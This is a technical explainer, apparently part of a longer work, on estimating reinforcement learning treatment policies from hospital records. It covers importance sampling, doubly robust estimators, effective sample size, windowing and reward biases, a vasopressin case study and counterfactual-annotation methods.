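# Evaluating reinforcement learning policies between logged data and live trials

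## How a policy is judged from records of past decisions

Reinforcement learning produces rules, called policies, for making a series of decisions in which each choice affects the next situation and the result may not be known until the end. Researchers have used it to develop policies for dosing drugs, setting ventilators and steering cars. A live trial would show how well a policy works, but its performance has to be estimated before it is put to use, because a bad dosing policy can kill patients before anyone notices the problem. Researchers therefore mostly start with records of past decisions by doctors or drivers, and use them to estimate what would have happened under the new policy.

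### One case and its vocabulary

Septic shock is a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Doctors treat it first with norepinephrine, which narrows the blood vessels, and sometimes add a second drug, vasopressin. No randomized trial has established when to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a reinforcement learning program on the records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals to find a rule for that decision.

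The researchers divided each hospital stay into hours, up to 120. The *state* describes the patient at a given hour, using 14 changing measurements, including vital signs and laboratory results, and fixed facts such as age. The *action* is the choice made in that hour, here whether to start vasopressin. The *reward* is a number that scores what followed. *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a guide that teaches clinicians to read such studies, gives two of the scores: a death subtracted 20 points, and a drop in the norepinephrine dose added 1. A *trajectory* is one patient's full recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards.

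A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of taking each action. Two policies matter in every evaluation. The *behaviour policy* produced the data; in a hospital it is the habits of the doctors, which nobody has written down and which analysts have to estimate from the records. The *target policy* is the new one on trial. Its *value* is the average total reward that patients would collect if it were in charge:

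$$V(\pi)=\text{average over patients treated by }\pi\text{ of }\big(r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_T\big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The vasopressin team set it at 0.99 per hour, so a reward in hour 120 counted about 30% as much as the same reward in hour 1. Value is measured in reward points, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean fewer deaths. Murray and colleagues point out that small hourly rewards for a falling norepinephrine dose can add up to more than the penalty for death.

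The rule produced by this training differs considerably from what doctors do. Among 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals, doctors started vasopressin in 31%, while the rule would have started it in 87%. Even when both started the drug, they chose the same hour for only 338 of 2,362 patients, or 14%. The records therefore include many patients with septic shock but relatively few who were treated as the rule recommends. *Off-policy evaluation* (OPE) means estimating the value of a target policy from data that a different policy produced. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a condition of responsible use wherever a bad policy is costly or dangerous.

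### Three estimators for a single decision

The methods are easiest to understand with one decision per patient, where each record contains a context, one action and one reward. Statisticians call this a *contextual bandit*. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a hospital choosing a potassium dose.

In an invented example with 1,000 patient records, the reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not, and for simplicity all patients are alike. Doctors gave the high dose to 5% of the patients, and 40 of those 50 recovered. The target policy always gives the high dose.

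*Importance sampling* reweights the outcomes in the log. Each one counts in proportion to how much likelier the target policy $\pi_e$ was than the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ to take the recorded action:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho_i\,r_i,\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_e(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

Each high-dose record gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, and the other 950 get zero. The estimate is 20 × 40 / 1,000 = 0.80, which matches the actual recovery rate. If chance had instead put 65 patients on the high dose and 52 had recovered, the recovery rate would still be 80%, but the estimate would be 1.04, an impossible rate of 104%. *Weighted importance sampling* prevents this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, but it introduces some bias in small samples. The vasopressin team used the weighted form and estimated that their rule scored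 31 reward points above the doctors (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the 628 California patients they had held back, the interval was −48 to 129.

The *direct method* fits a model $\hat R$ that predicts the reward from state and action, and then averages its predictions for the actions the target policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat R(s_i,\pi_e),\qquad \hat R(s,\pi_e)=\sum_{a}\pi_e(a\mid s)\,\hat R(s,a)$$

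Suppose the model learned mostly from low-dose patients and predicts 0.70 for the high dose. The estimate for a policy that gives every patient the high dose is then 0.70, regardless of which patients received which dose. This estimate varies little from sample to sample, but it is wrong. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) attribute this weakness to fitting the model without considering the target policy, so the model may be accurate mainly for actions that policy would never take.

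The *doubly robust estimator* starts from the model's prediction and corrects it with the model's own errors, wherever the log has a real outcome to compare:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\hat R(s_i,\pi_e)+\rho_i\big(r_i-\hat R(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

With 50 high-dose patients, the model predicted 35 recoveries and the log shows 40. The correction is 20 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.10, which raises the estimate from 0.70 to 0.80. With 65 high-dose patients, the estimate is 0.83.

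| Estimator | 50 high-dose patients, 40 recover | 65 high-dose patients, 52 recover |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Direct method | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Doubly robust | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The doubly robust estimator gets its name from a second property, which is that it has no bias if either the reward model or the action probabilities are correct. If the analysts misjudge the doctors' habits and use a weight of 18 where 20 is correct, the importance sampling estimate in the 50-patient sample drops to 0.72, while the doubly robust estimate drops only to 0.79. Dudík and colleagues proved that the estimator's bias is the average product of the error in the reward model and the relative error in the action probabilities, so the bias is very small when both errors are small.

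Researchers compared the estimators on nine public classification data sets. They hid everything except the score of one randomly chosen label per example and repeated the estimation 500 times on each data set. Importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, but the doubly robust estimator had the lower root mean squared error (RMSE, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value). The direct method was badly biased because a linear model could not fit the scores. The experiment favoured the methods that use weights, because the logged choices were random by design and the researchers knew the behaviour policy exactly, whereas a hospital's behaviour policy is unknown.

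### Support and effective sample size

All of these formulas require *support*, which means that if the target policy might take an action in a state, the behaviour policy must have had some chance of taking it there.

$$\pi_e(a\mid s)>0\;\Rightarrow\;\pi_b(a\mid s)>0$$

Mandyam and colleagues note that no off-policy method can reliably evaluate a policy that recommends a new drug if the hospital has never prescribed it. The calculation will still return a number. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, give the resulting bias for importance sampling, which amounts to scoring every unsupported action as zero. If a death subtracts 20 points, a score of zero can make a dangerous action look better than it is.

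A reward model extrapolates to actions missing from the records, which can go wrong in a different way. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy trained on sepsis records that recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The data included no cases in which they were left untreated, so it contained no evidence against doing so.

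Support is a yes-or-no condition, and a log can meet it while holding almost no useful information. *Effective sample size* measures how much is left after weighting:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on record $i$. The formula returns the full number of records when all weights are equal, and 1 when a single record carries all the weight. In the potassium example, 50 records each have a weight of 20 and the rest have a weight of 0, so the effective sample size is (50 × 20)² / (50 × 20²) = 50. For this question, the hospital's 1,000 records are only as precise as 50. The standard error on the recovery rate is nearly 6 percentage points, compared with a little over 1 if 1,000 patients had received the high dose.

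The effective sample size can be small even in a large registry. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated policies for preventing blood clots in 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with six possible treatments and only two decisions per patient, and the effective sample size was 93.6. Doctors had used the most common treatment about 35 times as often as the rarest, so few patients' records can be used to evaluate a policy that favours the rarer treatments.

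### Why long treatments are harder

With several decisions per patient, the weight on a trajectory is the product of the ratios at every step:

$$\rho_{1:T}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Suppose the target policy chooses a single action in each situation, and doctors choose that same action half the time at each of ten decisions, independently. The chance that a record matches the policy throughout is (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024, and each matching record gets a weight of 1,024. A log of 1,000 patients would contain about one matching record on average, and more than a third of such logs would contain none. If doctors agree with the policy 90% of the time at each decision, 35% of records match over ten decisions, but only about three in a million match over 120.

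Gottesman and colleagues divided sepsis patients' stays into four-hour blocks, each with 25 possible combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had nonzero weight when the learned policy was evaluated. Their stays averaged 3.7 blocks, against 13 for the whole cohort, because there are fewer chances in a short stay for the doctors' treatment to differ from the policy's. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice left only 167 patients with nonzero weight. Under one of the weighted estimators, a policy of never treating anybody scored highest, because the calculation included only patients who had needed no treatment.

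Newer policies have the same problem. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy in which a language model proposes doses that clinicians might give and a separate model picks among them. On 500 held-out patients, its effective sample size was 1.9, with one patient carrying about two thirds of the total weight, even after the researchers capped each single ratio at 20. A network trained purely to imitate the clinicians had an effective sample size of 2.46. Small departures at each step multiply over a stay, so a policy that stays close to current practice may still not give a usable estimate.

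One way to reduce the variance is *per-decision importance sampling*, which weights each reward only by the decisions up to that point, because later decisions cannot have affected it. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) proved that the variance of ordinary importance sampling grows exponentially with the number of decisions under mild assumptions, and that the per-decision form can reduce this to polynomial growth in some cases. The per-decision form can also increase the variance, and doubles it in a two-step example from the same paper. Where the only reward is survival at the end of the stay, as in much sepsis work, it changes nothing, because that reward comes after every decision.

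The direct method avoids the product of ratios. For sequences, it usually takes the form of *fitted Q evaluation*, which trains a model to predict all future reward from a state and an action. Each training target is the reward just received plus the model's own prediction for the next state under the target policy, and the fitting repeats until the predictions settle. This is far steadier than multiplying ratios, but errors in one round carry into later ones. Estimates from fitted models can be far off. In the 2018 sepsis data, a fitted model of a different kind gave the learned policy a value of about 70, on a scale where Gottesman and colleagues estimated that saving every patient would score about 50. A sequential doubly robust estimator adds weighted corrections to the model at each step, which reintroduces the products of ratios. When the effective sample size is near 2, those corrections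 rest on about two patients, so the estimate is no more reliable than the model being corrected.

All the estimators also assume that the recorded state includes everything the doctors acted on that also affected the outcome. If doctors gave more of the drug to patients who looked worse in ways the chart missed, the drug will look harmful under any of the estimators. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, therefore treats agreement between estimators as a useful diagnostic that doesn't test their shared assumptions.

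### Online and intermediate evaluation

*Online evaluation* means letting the target policy act and averaging the rewards it collects. Every weight is 1, so 1,000 patients give an effective sample size of 1,000. There is no support problem, because the policy generates outcomes for its own actions. In a hospital, this requires clinicians to follow the policy's recommendations on real patients, and wrong recommendations could harm them.

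*Intermediate evaluation* is testing that adds information missing from the log without giving the policy unsupervised control of the real system. Running a better estimator on the same records does not qualify, because it adds no information. Using a second hospital's log may well improve support, but it is still off-policy evaluation. Zhao places several steps between a retrospective estimate and a controlled prospective study, including simulation, silent deployment and limited decision support. The new information can come from four sources.

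Human judgment can supplement logged data. For example, a clinician can look at a recorded case and estimate how the patient would have done on a different dose. This estimate is a *counterfactual annotation*, and Tang and Wiens call combining such annotations with logged data *semi-offline evaluation*. A policy can also be tested in a simulator that responds to its actions. Such a test can run in *closed loop*, where the policy's actions change what it sees next, whereas in *open loop* they have no effect on what follows.

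The live data stream is a third source. In a *silent trial*, also called shadow mode, the system runs on current patients, but the people giving care do not see its outputs. This open-loop test uses data as they actually arrive, including gaps and delays, but it provides no outcomes for actions the clinicians did not take.

Supervised use supplies some of those outcomes. The clinician decides the treatment and may accept, change or ignore the policy's advice. As Zhao observes, this tests the joint policy of clinician and algorithm, and its value may differ from that of the algorithm acting alone.

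## The case for a step between records and live trials

The argument for intermediate evaluation has four premises.

1. Records don't show how people would have fared under actions that nobody took.
2. If researchers make a mistake in preparing the records, an estimator that runs on the prepared records can repeat the mistake and still return a confident number.
3. A live trial exposes people to the policy before anyone has good evidence that it is safe.
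4. Rare harms appear only in numbers of patients far beyond what a first trial can enrol.

If all four hold, researchers should first learn what they can about the untaken actions without putting patients at risk, and only then run live trials. In *AI as an intervention*, Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument for medical AI in general. They argue that because randomized trials are expensive, developers should first run a system silently on live cases and estimate its effect on outcomes from records.

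Few developers do much testing between the records and live trials. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies that applied reinforcement learning to health records between 2016 and 2026. Forty-five relied entirely on past data, two used a simulator, and three, including one on insulin dosing, tested their policies on patients.

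Few people dispute the first premise. A review of AI in sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, concludes from it that most of these algorithms' recommendations are hypotheses rather than prescriptions. The gap matters more for policies that depart far from current practice, as the vasopressin rule does.

### Errors of timing

Staff record measurements and treatments whenever they happen, but most reinforcement learning programs are designed for evenly spaced decisions. Researchers therefore cut each hospital stay into windows of equal length, average the measurements in each window and treat all the doses in it as a single action. Forty-three of the 50 studies resampled their data in a similar way, and sepsis researchers usually use four-hour windows.

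It is hard to divide records into time windows without scrambling the order of events. If the average glucose in a window serves as the state for the insulin dose in that window, some of the readings may come after the dose and already reflect its effect. Researchers call this *look-ahead bias*. The recommended remedy is to take the state from the previous window, but that creates a different error. If a patient's glucose spikes at 10:20 and a nurse raises the insulin at 10:34, a window from 8:00 to 12:00 pairs the higher dose with the steady readings from 4:00 to 8:00. The spike then appears after the dose in the prepared data, so it looks like a result of the treatment rather than the reason for it.

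Frost and colleagues measured how often grouping records into time windows puts events in the wrong order, using data from 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. They found 39,342 occasions on which a high glucose reading came before an increase in insulin, typically by 14 minutes, and 2,049 on which a low reading came before a reduction, typically by 8 minutes. More than 70% of these pairs fell inside a single window and so came out in the wrong order, and wider windows made the problem worse.

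They then tested how the distortion affects a policy, using a type 1 diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved as a substitute for animal studies. Each insulin decision lasted a random time between 10 minutes and two hours. A competent but imperfect program took the clinician's role and generated the log. The researchers trained three learning algorithms on four versions of that log: the original, one that split every decision into 10-minute decisions, and two that used two-hour and four-hour windows. They repeated each training run 50 times and tested the resulting policies on virtual patients they had held back.

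Every algorithm trained on four-hour windows did worse than the program that had produced the data, and up to 60% worse than the same algorithm trained on the original log. Fitted Q evaluation did not reveal this. On the windowed data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, although its predictions on the original log were reasonably accurate.

The error came from the data, not the estimator, and keeping the original timing fixes it without a new kind of test. The simulator provided a true value to compare the estimates with, which no hospital log contains. The size of the effect may be different on a ward. The simulated decisions came at random times, whereas clinicians may act within minutes when a patient gets worse. The simulated patients also had only a few measurements, so averaging may have destroyed more of the useful information than it would on a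 ward.

Using real sepsis records, Sun and Tang (2026) found in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that window length also affected both the policies and their evaluation there. Windows of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall. Because they worked only from records, their comparison cannot show which policy would do best at the bedside.

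### Severity hidden in the reward

An error in the reward can also affect every later calculation. Rhee looked for this in the Korean stroke registry, where the reward came mainly from a disability score three months after the stroke, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). That score depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. Sicker patients also receive different treatment, so a fitted model's estimate of a drug's effect may include differences caused by severity.

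To test for this, Rhee trained a second model to predict each patient's disability from 743 facts that did not include treatment. This model accounted for 70% of the variation between patients. Rhee then replaced the raw score with the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes, and re-estimated how much the learned policy improved on the doctors.

| Outcome in the reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
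|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| The same, with both parts adjusted for expected outcome | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year, adjusted for expected outcome | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

The adjustment should not have changed the gap between the learned policy and the doctors, because the prediction uses only facts fixed before treatment and so subtracts the same amount from the value of any policy. The gap nearly vanished, which suggests that the original estimate counted differences in severity as treatment benefit. The one-year figures are cleaner evidence of this than the three-month figures, because the adjusted three-month reward also dropped a separate penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery.

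The *E-value*, a common safeguard, would have missed the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The estimate of +0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which makes it look very robust. Rhee explains that the E-value concerns factors missing from the data, while here the bias came in through the reward. The 18.37 is also questionable because Rhee obtained it by dividing the gain by its standard error, so a more precise estimate gets a higher E-value even when the gain is no larger.

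This is weaker evidence than the insulin experiment, because nobody knows the policy's true value. The adjustment may have removed some real benefit, up to 27% of it by Rhee's more cautious estimate. There was also little benefit to find. Even the gain of +0.0101 is about 6% of one point on the disability scale, and more than 80% of the patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were already receiving the anticoagulants that guidelines recommend. Rhee also found the fault by using the same registry that had produced the misleading estimate. A careful analyst can sometimes expose an error in how records were prepared without going beyond the records, but only by suspecting that particular error.

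### The vasopressin rule

The vasopressin study has a more impressive result. In the records from outside the California hospitals, Kalimouttou and colleagues compared hours when doctors acted as the rule recommended with hours when they didn't. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, they found that agreement with the rule was associated with 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

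The result depends on choices that have no obviously right answer. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or gave every part of the reward the same weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. Hrishee Vaidya, a co-author of the insulin experiment, reviewed the study in *OVISS* on The Bottom Line, a website that appraises intensive care studies, and pointed out an oddity in the reward. Each hour of survival earned a point and death cost 20, so on those two items a patient who left intensive care alive after 24 hours scored the same as one who died after 44.

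Hidden differences between patients could also account for the whole effect. The E-value was 1.46, meaning that an unrecorded factor linked to both agreement with the rule and death by about 46% each would be enough. Murray and colleagues name some candidates missing from the data, such as the choice of antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. The vasopressin team checked for hidden bias using an outcome the drug cannot affect, whether a death fell in an odd or an even hour. They found no significant association, but the odds ratio was 1.17 with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44. A false association as strong as the claimed benefit would have an odds ratio of about 1.23 in that direction, which is well inside the interval, so passing this check is only mildly reassuring.

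The estimated effect is smaller in randomized trials of vasopressin and related drugs. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. Those trials tested whether the drug helps, while the rule is about when to start it, so both results can be right. Still, the record-based estimate is larger than the trials would suggest.

Kalimouttou and colleagues say that bedside use requires randomized trials. A trial of a closely related question began more than a year before they published. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, describe how nurses at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated each month between starting vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and waiting until it reached 0.4. The trial bears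 on the learned rule's main advice, to start earlier, because the rule's median starting point of 0.20 lies between the two thresholds, while doctors in the records had waited until 0.37. It does not test the rule itself, which weighs many measurements at once.

### How many patients a safety claim needs

Suppose a policy causes a serious harm in a proportion $p$ of patients, independently of one another. The chance of seeing no harm at all in $n$ patients is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

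$$(1-p)^n=0.05\;\Rightarrow\;p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. If none of 100 patients is harmed, the true harm rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients if no events occur, or about 4,700 if one does. Peltan and colleagues planned for about 2,050 patients under two strategies, or roughly 1,025 each. If one strategy never caused a particular harm in its 1,025 patients, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as 1 in 340.

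The rule of three covers only harms that someone can recognize as caused by the policy, such as a tenfold overdose. Many harms from a bad dosing policy would look like effects of the illness. About a third of patients with septic shock die anyway, and nobody can pick out the deaths that a slightly worse rule added. Researchers would have to compare death rates. By the standard sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting one extra death per 1,000 patients against a background of 33% would require about 3.5 million patients in each group, more than any trial will ever enroll. Because outcomes alone will reveal only the large or unmistakable harms, researchers have reason to look for dangerous recommendations before anyone acts on them.

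A simulator can easily supply 3,000 runs, or 3 million, but the rule of three then bounds the rate of harm only in the simulator. Whether the bound holds for patients depends on how well the simulator represents them, which more runs don't improve.

### False confidence

One objection is that every intermediate test relies on its own assumptions. A clinician may misjudge what another dose would have done. A simulator may leave out the complication that matters, and a silent trial yields no outcomes for actions that only the policy would have taken. If a policy passes all of these tests, the people supervising it may trust it more than they should once it reaches patients, and watch it less closely.

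A hypothetical example shows how serious this could be. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate policies are better than current practice, and that a simulator passes 80% of the better ones and 30% of the others. Then 350 policies pass, 80 (23%) of which are better. If clinicians review those 350 with the same error rates, and their errors are independent of the simulator's, 44% of the policies that pass both checks are better. If the clinicians instead make the same errors as the simulator, all 350 pass again and the share stays at 23%.

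These tests are more useful for rejecting policies than for approving them. In the same example, 650 policies fail the simulator and only 20 of them are better than current practice, so a failure is a good reason to stop and find out why. In the insulin experiment, some policies scored well on the windowed data, but the simulator showed that they were worse than the program they had learned from. Joshi and colleagues describe a case from outside reinforcement learning, a program that predicts a type of kidney blockage in infants. It performed worse in a silent trial because the infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys and the format of the data had changed. The failure could not affect anyone's care, but Joshi and colleagues add that comparing the two groups of patients beforehand could have saved the time and expense.

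The reply assumes that the new test does not share the old one's faults, but it often does. A simulator fitted to hospital records inherits their faults, including windows that put cause after effect. Doctors who judge recorded cases trained in the same hospitals as the doctors who produced the data, or in similar ones, and they see the same incomplete chart. The diabetes simulator was a fair check on the windowed data because it runs on a model of the body, with its own settings for each virtual patient. Screening policies this way also loses some good ones. In the example, the simulator discards a fifth of the better policies, and nobody can tell which ones.

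### Going straight to a trial

Other critics would skip the intermediate step and run a small randomized trial with close monitoring. Randomization balances the groups on everything, including factors missing from the chart, which no simulator or expert opinion can do. For example, sepsis researchers have studied whether to start drugs that raise blood pressure before patients have received all their fluids. A systematic review, *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, found that observational studies contradicted one another and attributed this largely to differences in how sick the patients were and how each study defined its terms. In two large randomized trials, starting the drugs early did not improve survival in unselected patients.

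Peltan and colleagues show that such a trial need not be slow or burdensome. Every adult who received blood-pressure drugs for septic shock at the 13 hospitals entered the trial. The instruction to start vasopressin was built into the ordinary electronic order, and most of the data came from routine records. Clinicians could override the instruction whenever they thought it wrong for a patient. An independent board reviewed safety every six months. Enrolment was to take 18 months.

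But this was a large trial. The team calculated that about 2,050 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 33% to 27.6%. If earlier vasopressin reduced deaths by only 5%, as the pooled trials of the drug suggest, the death rate would fall from 33% to about 31.4%, and a trial would need about 25,000 patients for the same chance of detecting it. With 50 patients in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be plus or minus 18 percentage points. A trial of that size could expose practical failures, such as recommendations that arrive too late to use, but it could neither show a realistic benefit nor rule out a serious increase in deaths.

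Researchers also have to choose which policies to test. Frost and colleagues combined three algorithms with four versions of the data, giving 12 policies for one drug. Rhee tried 14 rewards. With 2,000 patients needed for each comparison, most candidates will never get a trial, so researchers have to discard them on other grounds. Intermediate tests can at least add information that the log lacks.

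These arguments do little to answer the critics in a case like vasopressin. Both strategies in the trial were within normal practice, so patients received only treatment they might have been given anyway. The learned rule mostly recommends starting a familiar drug somewhat earlier, at norepinephrine doses where some doctors already start it. A trial in which clinicians could overrule it would add little risk, and simulation or expert review beforehand might mainly cause delay. But the sepsis policy that Gottesman and colleagues described recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. A randomized trial of that policy would have had to withhold treatment from those patients to answer a question that an intensive care doctor could have settled by reading the recommendation.

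## Asking experts about the actions nobody took

Most policies are not obviously wrong to a doctor, and an impression that the advice looks reasonable doesn't measure how good a policy is. In semi-offline evaluation, doctors instead provide numbers, called counterfactual annotations, that an estimator can combine with the real outcomes in the log. Tang and Wiens, who introduced the method in 2023, recommend it only for policies that have passed every check on past data, because experts' time is expensive.

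In the simplest version, the doctor answers without knowing what the policy recommends. Tang and Wiens consider this an advantage over the usual practice of showing clinicians the recommendations and asking whether they make sense, which is more prone to confirmation bias.

### What the annotator has to predict

With one decision per patient, the annotator predicts the reward. A patient received the low dose of potassium, and the annotator estimates what the reward would have been on the high dose. If the reward is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, the answer can be a probability of recovery. The method assumes that the answers are right on average. If $g$ is the annotation for an untaken action $\tilde a$ in state $s$, and $\bar R(s,\tilde a)$ is the true average reward, then

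$$\mathbb{E}[g\mid s,\tilde a]=\bar R(s,\tilde a)$$

Single answers can miss by a lot under this assumption, provided that the errors cancel out.

With many decisions, the next reward is not enough, because a different action now changes everything that follows. The annotator has to predict the total future reward if the patient receives $\tilde a$ now and the target policy makes every later decision. Reinforcement learning researchers write this quantity as $Q^{\pi_e}$:

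$$\mathbb{E}[g_t\mid s_t,\tilde a]=Q_t^{\pi_e}(s_t,\tilde a)$$

This question is much harder. At hour 10 of a 120-hour stay in the vasopressin data, for example, the annotator would have to predict how the patient responds to starting the drug, and then what the learned rule would do an hour later, given 14 measurements that the response has already altered. The annotator would have to repeat this for up to 110 more hours, then add up the points for survival, falling norepinephrine doses and death. Tang and Wiens concede that such annotations may be impossible to get. The answers would also apply to only one policy, and the annotators could no longer work without knowing how that policy behaves.

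Clinicians can more easily predict what would happen if one action changed and usual care then resumed. They have some experience of that situation, they don't need to know the target policy, and one set of answers can serve for any number of policies. But their answers describe outcomes under usual care, and evaluating the target policy requires predicting what would happen if clinicians kept following it.

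### Why an annotation can't simply join the log

Tang and Wiens show with a small example that simply adding an annotation to the log as another record can give a wrong estimate, even when the annotation is correct.

Their example has two equally common states and two actions. In medical terms, suppose that patients of type A always recover (reward 1) and patients of type B never do (reward 0), whichever of two treatments they get. Every policy is then worth 0.5. Doctors have only used the standard treatment, and the log holds one patient of each type. The target policy would give type A the new treatment and type B the standard one. Ordinary importance sampling gives the type A record a weight of zero, because the policy would never have chosen the treatment that patient got. Only the type B record counts, and its reward is 0, so the estimate is 0.

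Now an expert reviews the type A patient and correctly says that the new treatment would also have led to recovery. The analysts add this as a third record. In the enlarged log, type A patients received each treatment half the time, so the weights are 0/0.5 = 0 for the real type A record, 1/0.5 = 2 for the annotation and 1/1 = 1 for the type B record:

$$\frac{1}{3}\big(0\times 1+2\times 1+1\times 0\big)=\frac{2}{3}$$

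The estimate is too high because the enlarged log contains two type A patients for every type B patient, while the hospital sees equal numbers. Annotating the type B patient as well would restore the balance in this example. But in practice, experts will decline some questions and analysts will ask about some kinds of patients more than others, which would change the mix of patients in the log.

### Splitting each record's weight

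Tang and Wiens fix this by giving every record a total weight of 1, so each patient counts once however many annotations they have. They divide that weight between the real outcome and any annotations attached to it. In the type A record, the real outcome gets weight $\alpha$ and the annotation gets $1-\alpha$. The type B record has no annotation, so its real outcome keeps the full weight.

The divided data look like the product of doctors who sometimes used the new treatment. Tang and Wiens call the habits of these imaginary doctors the *augmented behaviour policy*:

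$$\pi_{b^+}(a\mid s)=\bar W(a\mid s,a)\,\pi_b(a\mid s)+\sum_{a'\neq a}\bar W(a\mid s,a')\,\pi_b(a'\mid s)$$

Here $\bar W(a\mid s,a')$ is the average weight on information about action $a$ in records where the doctors took action $a'$. The first term covers real outcomes of $a$, and the sum covers annotations about $a$ for patients who received a different action. For type A patients in the example, the augmented policy gives the standard treatment with probability $\alpha$ and the new one with probability $1-\alpha$.

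The new estimator, *counterfactual-augmented importance sampling* (C-IS), uses this policy in the denominator of every ratio:

$$\hat V_{\text{C-IS}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[w_i^{a_i}\,\rho^+(a_i\mid s_i)\,r_i+\sum_{\tilde a\neq a_i}w_i^{\tilde a}\,\rho^+(\tilde a\mid s_i)\,g_i^{\tilde a}\Big],\qquad \rho^+(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_{b^+}(a\mid s)}$$

The type A patient's real outcome drops out of the estimate because the policy never chooses the standard treatment for that patient. The annotation has a weight of $1-\alpha$ and a ratio of $1/(1-\alpha)$. These cancel, so its reward of 1 counts in full. The type B patient contributes 0, so the average is 0.5, which is correct. In this example, any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same result.

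The method also works when experts annotate only some of the patients in a state. In a second example from the same paper, two identical patients both received the standard treatment, every treatment earns a reward of 1, and only the first patient has an annotation. The first record puts a weight of 0.8 on the real outcome and 0.2 on the annotation, while the second keeps its full weight on the real outcome. The new treatment's average weight is therefore 0.1. For a policy that always uses the new treatment, the estimated value is 0.2 × (1/0.1) × 1 = 2 from the first record and 0 from the second. The single annotation counts double to make up for the missing one, so the average is 1, which is the policy's true value.

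If every untaken action has an annotation, the analysts can give equal weight to each action. The augmented behaviour policy is then the same for every action, and the formula becomes very simple:

$$\hat V_{\text{C*-IS}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\pi_e(a_i\mid s_i)\,r_i+\sum_{\tilde a\neq a_i}\pi_e(\tilde a\mid s_i)\,g_i^{\tilde a}\Big]$$

Each patient's score is an average of one real outcome and the experts' answers, weighted by how often the policy would choose each action. The calculation doesn't need the doctors' own action probabilities, which analysts in a hospital would otherwise have to estimate. Hidden differences between patients can still distort the result, because the real outcomes for a treatment come from the patients whom doctors selected for it.

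### Missing and mistaken annotations

C-IS requires a weaker form of support than ordinary importance sampling does:

$$\pi_e(a\mid s)>0\;\Rightarrow\;\pi_{b^+}(a\mid s)>0$$

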